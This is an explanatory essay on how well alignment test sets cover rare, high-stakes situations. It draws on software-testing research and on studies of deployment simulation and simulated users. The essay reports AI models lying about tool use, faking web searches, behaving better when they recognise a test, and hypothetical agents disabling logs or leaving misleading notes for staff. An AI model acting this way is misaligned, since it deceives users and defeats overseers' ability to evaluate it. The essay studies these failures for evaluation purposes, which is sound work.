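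If a model's hidden states were identical for the prompts with and without a reviewer, it would behave the same way in both cases, and training on one would also correct the other. But the right behaviour may differ. An agent might reasonably take a risky step when a reviewer can reverse it, but should stop when nobody can. A model with identical hidden states for both prompts cannot learn to act differently, and a coverage score based on its activations would not reveal the problem.

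None of these measures takes severity into account. In Wei and colleagues' case study, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs. Nearest-neighbour coverage weights every reference prompt equally. By OpenAI's figures, about five messages in a representative sample of 10,000 would show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a synthetic set that missed all of them would lose only 0.05 percentage points of coverage.

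Nearest-neighbour coverage is the easiest of these measures to correct, because it is a simple average over reference prompts. A developer could weight each prompt by the harm a failure would cause. If those five messages each had a weight of 1,000 and the rest a weight of 1, failing to cover them would lower the score by a third. But a situation missing from the reference set would still have no weight.

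## Whether higher coverage means more failures found

A developer who raises a coverage score needs to know whether the new prompts expose failures that the old ones missed. Software engineers have debated a similar question, which they call test adequacy, for more than forty years. They ask when a set of tests is good enough to justify stopping or trusting the result. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of the field, reports that researchers first looked for an ideal criterion, realised that no computable one existed, and turned to practical approximations. Much of the debate has been about whether those approximations work better than choosing tests at random.

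### Partition testing and random testing

In partition testing, a tester divides all possible inputs into classes, such as the cells in a table of situations, and tries some inputs from each. In random testing, the tester ignores the classes and draws from all the inputs together. If θ is the overall failure rate, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)^n

If the tester instead draws nᵢ tests from each class i, whose failure rate is θᵢ, the probability is

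1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the classes.

Duran and Ntafos simulated partition testing and random testing in 1984 and found little difference between them, even though partition testing leaves no class out. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the simulations with many more settings. In one setting, 25 classes received one test each. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Partition testing had a 75% chance of finding a failure, compared with 66% for random testing. However they varied this model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing, and a modest number of extra random tests made up the difference.

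Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing, which divides inputs into classes, helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. When they made the failure-prone classes rarer, so that random tests seldom reached them, the gap between partition and random testing widened to 71% against 48%. In another experiment, they made most of the classes rare in this way. Partition testing was clearly better if there was at least a 1% chance that all the inputs in a given rare class would fail, but random testing was better if that chance was 0.1%.

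Tail cases are rare by definition, so partition testing is the better way to find them if the developer has some reason to suspect them. Hamlet and Taylor made the same exception for catastrophic failures, calling partition testing the only way to attack them, because users may otherwise discover them too late.

They also proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to fail, such as a routine that has failed before or one that makes a programmer uneasy. For a language model, the equivalent might be situations that resemble past incidents or those in which the developer's principles conflict. Dimensions that don't affect the failure rate are much less useful. If a developer adds ten languages to a table of situations, the table has ten times as many cells, but the extra prompts reveal more failures only if the model behaves worse in some of those languages.

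### What 1,000 tests can find

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 20,000 deployment conversations, and a tester can run at most 1,000 tests. The tester suspects that the failures occur when the model acts as an unattended agent, which happens in 0.1% of conversations. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure under two assumptions. Under the first, all the failures occur in unattended-agent conversations, so the model misbehaves in 5% of them. Under the second, the same number of failures is spread evenly across all the other conversations.

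| How the tester divides 1,000 tests | Failures all in unattended agents | Failures all elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 for unattended agents, 999 for the rest | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 60 for unattended agents, 940 for the rest | 95.4% | 4.6% |
| 500 for each | over 99.9% | 2.5% |

A random sample contains about one unattended agent, so it will probably miss the failures even if they all involve unattended agents. An equal split would almost certainly find them in that case. But if the tester's suspicion is wrong, the equal split halves the number of tests that can find a failure and does worse than random testing.

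The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so an equal split is better if the tester thinks there is more than about a 2.5% chance that the failures involve unattended agents. With 60 tests for unattended agents, a chance of about 0.3% is enough, because the tester gives up little elsewhere.

The odds of finding a failure fall as the list of suspected situations grows. With 99 suspected situations and one class for everything else, an equal split gives each class ten tests. If one suspected situation has a failure rate of 5%, ten tests have a 40% chance of revealing it. If the failures are instead in the class for everything else, the chance of finding one falls to 0.05%. A developer who keeps adding situations without adding tests can therefore cover more situations while becoming less likely to find the failures in any one of them.

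### How to divide tests between situations

Weyuker and Jeng explained the simulation results mathematically in 1991. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), they showed that partition testing can be many times weaker than random testing if the classes with failures receive too few tests, but is never worse if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to classes of different sizes. Partition testing is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing, wherever the failures are, only if each class receives tests in proportion to its size.

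That guarantee helps little with tail cases. The proportional rule, used in the second row of the table, raises the chance of finding the failures among unattended agents only from 4.9% to 5.0%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is conservative and suits testers who have no information about where failures are. In a trial on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of the rule improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

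They also describe a result by Tsoukalas and colleagues that takes harm into account. If the tests find no failures, the upper limit on expected harm is lowest when each class gets tests in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the harm a failure there would cause. For the imaginary model described at the start, this rule would assign about 345 of 1,000 tests to the unsupervised hospital agent, although it appears in only 1 conversation in 100,000. The developer needs estimates of frequency and harm, but does not need to know the failure rates in advance.

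Later work was more favourable to partition testing in general. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, showed that earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating the failure rates as known. Real testers are uncertain about these rates, and partition testing does better when that uncertainty is included. In the example above, a tester who considers the two assumptions equally likely has about a 51% chance of finding a failure with an equal split and a 4.9% chance with random tests. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also concluded that some earlier claims about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong.

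Cost can reverse the result. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared random testing with an ideal systematic method that tries each class exactly once, where all inputs in a class either fail or succeed together. To show that a program works for a share x of its inputs, each systematic test can take at most

1 ÷ (e × x × (1 − x))

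times as long as a random one before random testing becomes faster. For 90% of inputs, the limit is about 4 times. For 99.999%, the same formula gives about 37,000 times. In their simulations the limit was generally stricter than the formula suggests, but it could be looser when a few huge classes existed alongside many tiny ones, which is probably what deployment looks like. A carefully designed prompt for a tail case may therefore be worth far more effort than a prompt copied from a log of ordinary conversations.

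All of these results assume that the tester samples evenly within each class, but generators do not. When asked for scenarios with an unattended agent, a generator might always write the same dilemma about a logging system. If the model never fails on that dilemma, 500 prompts would find no failures, even if unattended agents fail 5% of the time overall.

### Code coverage and the size of the test set

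The debate also concerns code coverage, such as statement and branch coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs with between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random subsets of between 3 and 3,000 tests from those the programs' developers had written. They then used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and counted the mutants each subset detected.

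Subsets with higher coverage detected many more mutants. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the subsets in the same order, was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program. But larger subsets have higher coverage and detect more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the correlation was usually moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on subset size. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones.

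The study also measured what share of the mutants (deliberately inserted faults) the tests detected in the code they ran. In the database program HSQLDB, this share had a correlation of −0.35 with coverage. Subsets of tests with higher coverage ran more code but tended to detect a smaller share of the faults in it. A set of prompts could have the same weakness if a developer fills many new cells with prompts that hardly tempt the model to misbehave.

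Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding parts of a program that need more tests but should not be a target. Their subsets of tests rarely reached very high coverage, though, and some earlier studies had found that the benefit appears only at that level.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, objected to holding the number of tests constant. Developers write tests to exercise more of the program, not to reach a set number, and the additional tests help find more faults. Holding size constant therefore removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

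They also raised a statistical objection. When the outcome is whether a set detects one particular fault, its correlation with a normally distributed coverage score cannot exceed about 0.8. If 90% of the sets detect the fault, the maximum is 0.58, so even a perfect relationship can look moderate. This is a serious problem for a 2018 study of real faults by Papadakis and colleagues. It applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each set detected, so their low correlations still need another explanation.

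Chen and colleagues then made a comparison closer to what developers do. For each of 231 real faults, they picked tests at random from an existing pool and kept only those that covered something new. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the results with random sets of the same size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Choosing tests that detected new mutants also beat random choice. The best method chose for coverage first, then switched to mutants once coverage was complete.

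The two studies are compatible because a coverage score may be poor at ranking randomly drawn test sets of equal size and still be useful for choosing which test to add next. For prompts, this supports filling empty cells first when a developer can add only a few.

This evidence doesn't support stopping when every cell is full or deleting prompts that seem redundant. When Chen and colleagues reduced fault-detecting test sets while keeping the same coverage, the smaller sets were substantially less likely to detect the fault. Sets reduced with mutants mostly kept their ability to detect it.

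They also propose checking whether a coverage criterion is relevant to a known fault by measuring how often a test that meets a given goal also detects the fault. A developer could do the same with a known model failure. If the model hides its mistakes in 40% of prompts in one cell and 2% elsewhere, filling that cell is a good way to find the failure. If the rate is 2% in every cell, the dimensions do not capture what causes the failure, and filling cells will find it no faster than writing the same number of random prompts.

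### Evidence from language models

The most recent replication, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), still tested ordinary software, but language models wrote the tests. Eleven models wrote more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. Among sets of tests written by the same model, the correlation between coverage and real bugs detected was typically below 0.2. Coverage was more informative for comparing models. Across 13 models and settings, its correlation with the average share of mutants detected was between 0.54 and 0.82. If prompts behave similarly, a coverage score may be more useful for choosing between generators than for choosing between two sets of prompts from the same generator.

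The number of tests was almost unrelated to the share of mutants detected, unlike in the 2014 study. Coverage was also unreliable when the models saw only the faulty version of the code and had to write tests that exposed the fault. One likely reason is that the models sometimes mistook the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour. The same could happen in alignment testing if a model helps write the standard for judging its own responses.

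What tests cover may matter more than the percentage they cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes measuring how well tests cover the prompt used to generate a program, rather than the program's code. Tests chosen this way found over 30% more faults than tests chosen for code coverage. The faults were again in programs, so this result is not evidence about how a model behaves in a dangerous situation.

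Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested language models including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made altered copies. Some copies had small changes that did not affect the model's answer, while others had changes that caused an error, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If neuron coverage is a good sign of how well tests find faults, the copies that cause errors should raise it much more than the others.

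Coverage scores rose only slightly more with inputs that caused errors than with the harmless copies. In models of the type behind most chatbots, the share of neurons pushed outside their usual range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing inputs and 21.6 with the harmless copies. Across all the criteria and models, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant but too small to be of much use. The scores tracked variety better. They changed as expected in 26 of 33 comparisons for the variety of the inputs, and in 30 of 33 for the variety of their categories.

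An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), found significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary and malicious queries. These differences can help a developer recognise an attack, but they do not show that a prompt set with higher coverage finds more failures. The experiments on RACC do not show this either.

Nobody appears to have tested whether sets of alignment prompts with higher coverage expose more kinds of misbehaviour than other sets of the same size. In the closest result, Sorokin and colleagues' four-way combinatorial tests exposed no more kinds of failure than random choices from the same list of features. A study modelled on Chen and colleagues' comparison could answer this. Researchers would take a large pool of prompts on which a model's failures are already known, select some by the cells they add and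 others at random, and count the distinct failures in each selection.

### Varying outputs and unreliable judges

In the software studies, a test usually gives the same result every time. Böhme and Paul explicitly assume this. But a language model may behave well on a prompt once and badly the next time, so a single good response does not show that the prompt is safe.

For finding a failure, new prompts are at least as good as repeated runs of the same prompts, provided that the new prompts really differ. Suppose that in some cell one prompt in ten makes the model misbehave half the time, and the others never do. The average failure rate is then 5%. Running 60 different prompts once each has a 95% chance of revealing a failure. Running six prompts ten times each takes the same number of runs but has only a 47% chance, because all six may be prompts that never cause misbehaviour. Repeats are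 more useful once a failure has been found, to measure how often that prompt causes it.

Testing every cell can still miss a failure if each cell gets only one prompt. Suppose there are 100 cells with one prompt in each, so coverage is 100%. If one cell has a failure rate of 5% and the rest have none, there is a 95% chance that every response will be good. A tester who put 60 prompts in the bad cell and none elsewhere would report 1% coverage but would probably find the failure.

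The tester also has to recognise a failure when it happens. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of model-written code, counts tests that trigger a fault separately from tests that detect it. Coverage concerns whether a test triggers a failure, not whether the tester detects it. For example, a prompt may lead an agent to switch off a logging system, but the test will pass if the judge only looks for offensive or dangerous text in the agent's final message.

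Hamlet and Taylor warned that very large random tests are impractical without an oracle, an automatic way to decide whether each output is correct, and that there usually isn't one. Developers of language models often use another model as the judge, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures, about the rate of the classifier in *ASTRAL*, and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. In the earlier example, 20,000 random conversations would contain about one failure, and the judge would raise about 200 false alarms. If the failures all involved unattended agents, 500 prompts about them would contain about 25 failures. The judge would catch 22 or 23 of these and raise about five false alarms. Targeted prompts therefore make failures easier to confirm as well as to find.

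That calculation assumes that the judge is equally good in every situation. If it misses every case in which an agent leaves a misleading note for the morning staff, adding prompts will not reveal that failure. Developers could look for such gaps by using the idea behind mutants. For each cell, they would write several clearly wrong responses, mix them with good ones, and measure how many of the wrong ones the judge flags. A cell in which the judge misses most of the planted failures should not count as tested, however many prompts it contains.

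## Comparing generated prompts with real use

Real conversations are an alternative to a list of situations, and they include some that no developer would think to write. Sheahan (2026), an OpenAI researcher, argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. Williams and colleagues try to find such failures earlier, by giving a new model the openings of conversations that people had with the previous one. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

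1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grading model measures how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

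The last step sets the method apart from most tests, whose failure rates are not forecasts that anyone can check against later use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as extremist material, and nine concerned misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

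### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used before releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

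Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe response to the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, but the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Excluding extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the difficult prompts in seven. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a large amount. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

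The difficult prompts were real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues treat them as a strong example of traditional testing and suggest that handwritten or synthetic prompts might predict about as well as these, but they did not test any in the forecasting comparison. The study therefore shows that prompts chosen for their difficulty predict everyday failure rates poorly, but it offers only indirect evidence about model-written prompts.

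Deployment simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
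| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The simulation is mainly useful for warning of large changes, although it missed the rise in emotional reliance.

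The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been about three times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversations themselves were realistic enough. Synthetic prompts about agents may have more serious problems with unrealistic surroundings, because the generator has to invent these as well as the request.

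Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to identify the real one. At first, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

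### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. When they used 100,000 of these as openings, their forecasts for three models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

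Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting.

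An outside auditor can use WildChat to estimate roughly how common ordinary chat failures are, but not to judge how safely a model would run a hospital's servers.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses language models to create conversations about high-stakes risks, such as deception and escape from oversight. They had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on which model was better aligned in 53 of 55 pairs.

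This is surprising, because one method uses everyday chats and the other tries to provoke rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is correct. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If the second explanation is right, a good average on synthetic high-stakes scenarios is weak evidence of good high-stakes behaviour. A developer could investigate by comparing models on only the most serious scenarios.

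### How simulated users differ from real ones

A prompt can describe the right situation and still present a user unlike any real one. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models play users with the same goals as real WildChat users, in coding and writing tasks. A simple classifier could tell the real users from the simulated ones between 91% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model.

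The conversations were also grouped by how the user behaved. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models closest to real users, but it still failed to reproduce terse users who gave orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed. Many of the simulators behaved alike, so pooling them helped only a little. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the measured gap with real users on coding tasks from 0.246 to 0.226, compared with a gap of 0.028 between two groups of real users.

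The measured difference between simulators and real users depended on what the researchers embedded. They had a model describe each user's behaviour, then embedded the descriptions. When they embedded the conversations directly, all the simulators appeared close to real users, because the conversations shared subjects and vocabulary. Embeddings of synthetic prompts can hide how they differ from real ones in the same way.

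Simulated users can also make a model look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks. The same AI agent served them all and succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to volunteer details early and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. The people were also acting, so real customers might differ even more from simulated ones.

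Better instructions do not reliably solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told a model how people had behaved, some features became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with simulated users of a search tool, who averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several prompt changes failed to make their behaviour realistic, but further training of the model closed the gap.

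None of these studies covered dangerous situations, but the same tendencies could make generated versions of rare cases easier than real ones. A synthetic user at risk of suicide might explain the danger clearly in the first message, while a real one might only ask a short question about medication, but both prompts would be labelled "self-harm".

### Tests that models recognise

Another weakness of artificial scenarios is that models can often identify them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment.

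Recognising tests matters if it changes how a model behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it classifies a prompt as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 99% of test prompts correctly, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%. In deployment, where it classifies only 5.38% of prompts as tests, the rate will be about 9.5%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may take a harmful action on the basis that it has classified the situation as having no real consequences.

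A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. In 1.2–26.8% of alignment test cases, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. This is far below 99% but far above the 0.018% in real conversations. Broader reasoning about how it was being graded or overseen appeared in 62–76% of test cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment test results.

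The 99% figure partly reflects the choice of tests, which included competition maths questions and coding exercises. GPT-5.2 often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a different mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, each model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best, so the problem may grow as models improve.

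Replaying real conversations may not remove every clue. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages in a conversation with new ones, and the models' judgements still depended on which model had originally taken part. OpenAI's figure of 5.1% does not measure this effect, because GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model would continue its predecessor's.

High-stakes scenarios are especially hard to pass off as real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company, using a realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary tasks, the best model could distinguish the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still judged the sabotage scenarios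 to be more test-like than real use.

Souly and colleagues think a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be unavoidable, because many dangerous tasks are ones that developers probably don't yet give to models. They point out that this suspicion does not invalidate the test if the same task would arouse it in deployment. For example, a model might also mistake a real overnight transfer of hospital records for a test. The result is misleading when the suspicion comes from something found only in the test, such as an implausible tool or a user who writes like a language model.

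The problem remains in recent models. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this limited what its tests could show.

If a model learns in training to behave well on prompts that look artificial, some of that behaviour may depend on the model recognising them as artificial. More realistic prompts would reduce this risk, but only for situations the developer has thought to include.

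### Why past conversations miss tail cases

Real conversations are a poor standard for judging coverage of tail cases because the gravest situations are rare or absent in them. OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, which Williams and colleagues take as evidence that none occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

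Samples of agents' work are smaller. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used deployment simulation for that model on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as for its predecessor. A random sample of 54,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Because these tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, they would also be unlikely to include a hospital's servers.

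The main study left out some of the most likely sources of dangerous situations. Its ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The unattended hospital agent would probably run through the API or a business account, so even a much larger sample would not include it.

Past conversations also reflect what earlier models could do. People don't ask a model to run a system overnight until it can work that long, so the first model with this ability has no such conversations to replay. In one example of this problem, OpenAI's long-running model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

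Deployment simulation also usually generates only one new reply. If the previous model always asked for permission before changing a server, the saved conversations may never include a situation where a less careful model has already switched off the logs.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge a general limit of the method, which "can find only alignment failures that occur on prefixes used for resampling", where a prefix is the saved opening of a conversation. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but note that even this would fail if the saved openings do not bring out a new danger.

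A developer can still compare synthetic prompts with real conversations to find everyday situations missing from the synthetic set. Using the comparison to decide which synthetic prompts to remove needs more care. A set with 500 prompts about unattended agents will look unrepresentative beside ordinary traffic, and a developer who removes prompts until the two match will delete most of the rare situations.

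## Estimating failures too rare to have been seen

A developer may run thousands of prompts without seeing a single failure. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate can plausibly be. If the model fails with probability p on each independent prompt, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

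For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p after n clean prompts is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher failure rate would produce n clean prompts less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean prompts, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million clean prompts.

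Testing one situation at a time takes far fewer prompts. Suppose the unattended hospital agent appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If 300 prompts about it produce no failures, we can put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in that situation, and of about 1 in 10 million on its contribution to the overall failure rate. But this bound covers no other situation, and it holds only if the 300 prompts are a fair sample of the forms the situation takes in real use.

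### Software too critical to certify by testing

Engineers met the same limit with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

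They also checked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system will run for another s hours after t hours without failure is

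t ÷ (t + s)

By the same formula, a model that has handled 10,000 conversations correctly has a 50% chance of handling the next 10,000 without a failure, but only a 1% chance of handling the next million.

A good record with earlier products gives less assurance about the next one than one might expect. If n products built by the same method all met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the next one has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so. For a developer whose five earlier models were all safe, that chance is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this assumes the new model is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it can do things they could not.

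Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. Language models allow a similar speed-up because developers can run many conversations in parallel, which makes them easier to test than aircraft in this respect. Running 30 million tests would be expensive but possible. The judge then becomes the weak point, because wrongly flagging 1% of good responses would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same change in ordinary software, where cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs matter more.

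Retraining a model to fix a failure can introduce new faults, so clean results from before the fix are weaker evidence about the retrained model. A developer who finds a failure on the 20 millionth prompt and retrains the model can't simply test another 10 million and claim the original bound.

### The share of a generator's output still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate concerns unseen kinds of item, whether or not they involve failures. It gives the chance that the next item drawn will belong to a kind that has not yet appeared:

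unseen share ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ sample size

Prompts that are the only example of their kind in a sample are called singletons. Their share of the sample estimates the chance that one more prompt will be of a new kind, because a prompt in the sample would have been new to the rest only if it was a singleton.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on random inputs to find crashes. In 12 hours, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on a library for reading images and found no crash. Those inputs had taken 447 paths through the code exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. The first input to crash the library would count as taking a new path, so these figures are also upper bounds on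 the chance that the next input will reveal a crash.

Now suppose a developer groups 10,000 synthetic prompts into clusters of similar situations, and 1,200 clusters contain only one prompt. The estimate is 1,200/10,000, so about 12% of the generator's output lies in clusters that have not yet appeared. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound for this estimate by McAllester and Ortiz. With at least 95% confidence, the error is no more than

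1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

For N = 10,000, this is about 5 percentage points, so the unseen share is probably between 7% and 17%.

Böhme also estimates the number of unseen kinds as approximately the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 1,200 clusters contain one prompt and 400 contain two, the estimate is about 1,200² ÷ 800 = 1,800 unseen clusters. Together they make up 12% of the output, so a typical one would appear about once in 15,000 prompts.

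All these numbers depend on how finely the developer divides the prompts into clusters. If every prompt counts as its own cluster, the unseen share is 100%. If prompts with and without a reviewer on duty fall in the same cluster, the estimate can't show that one kind is missing.

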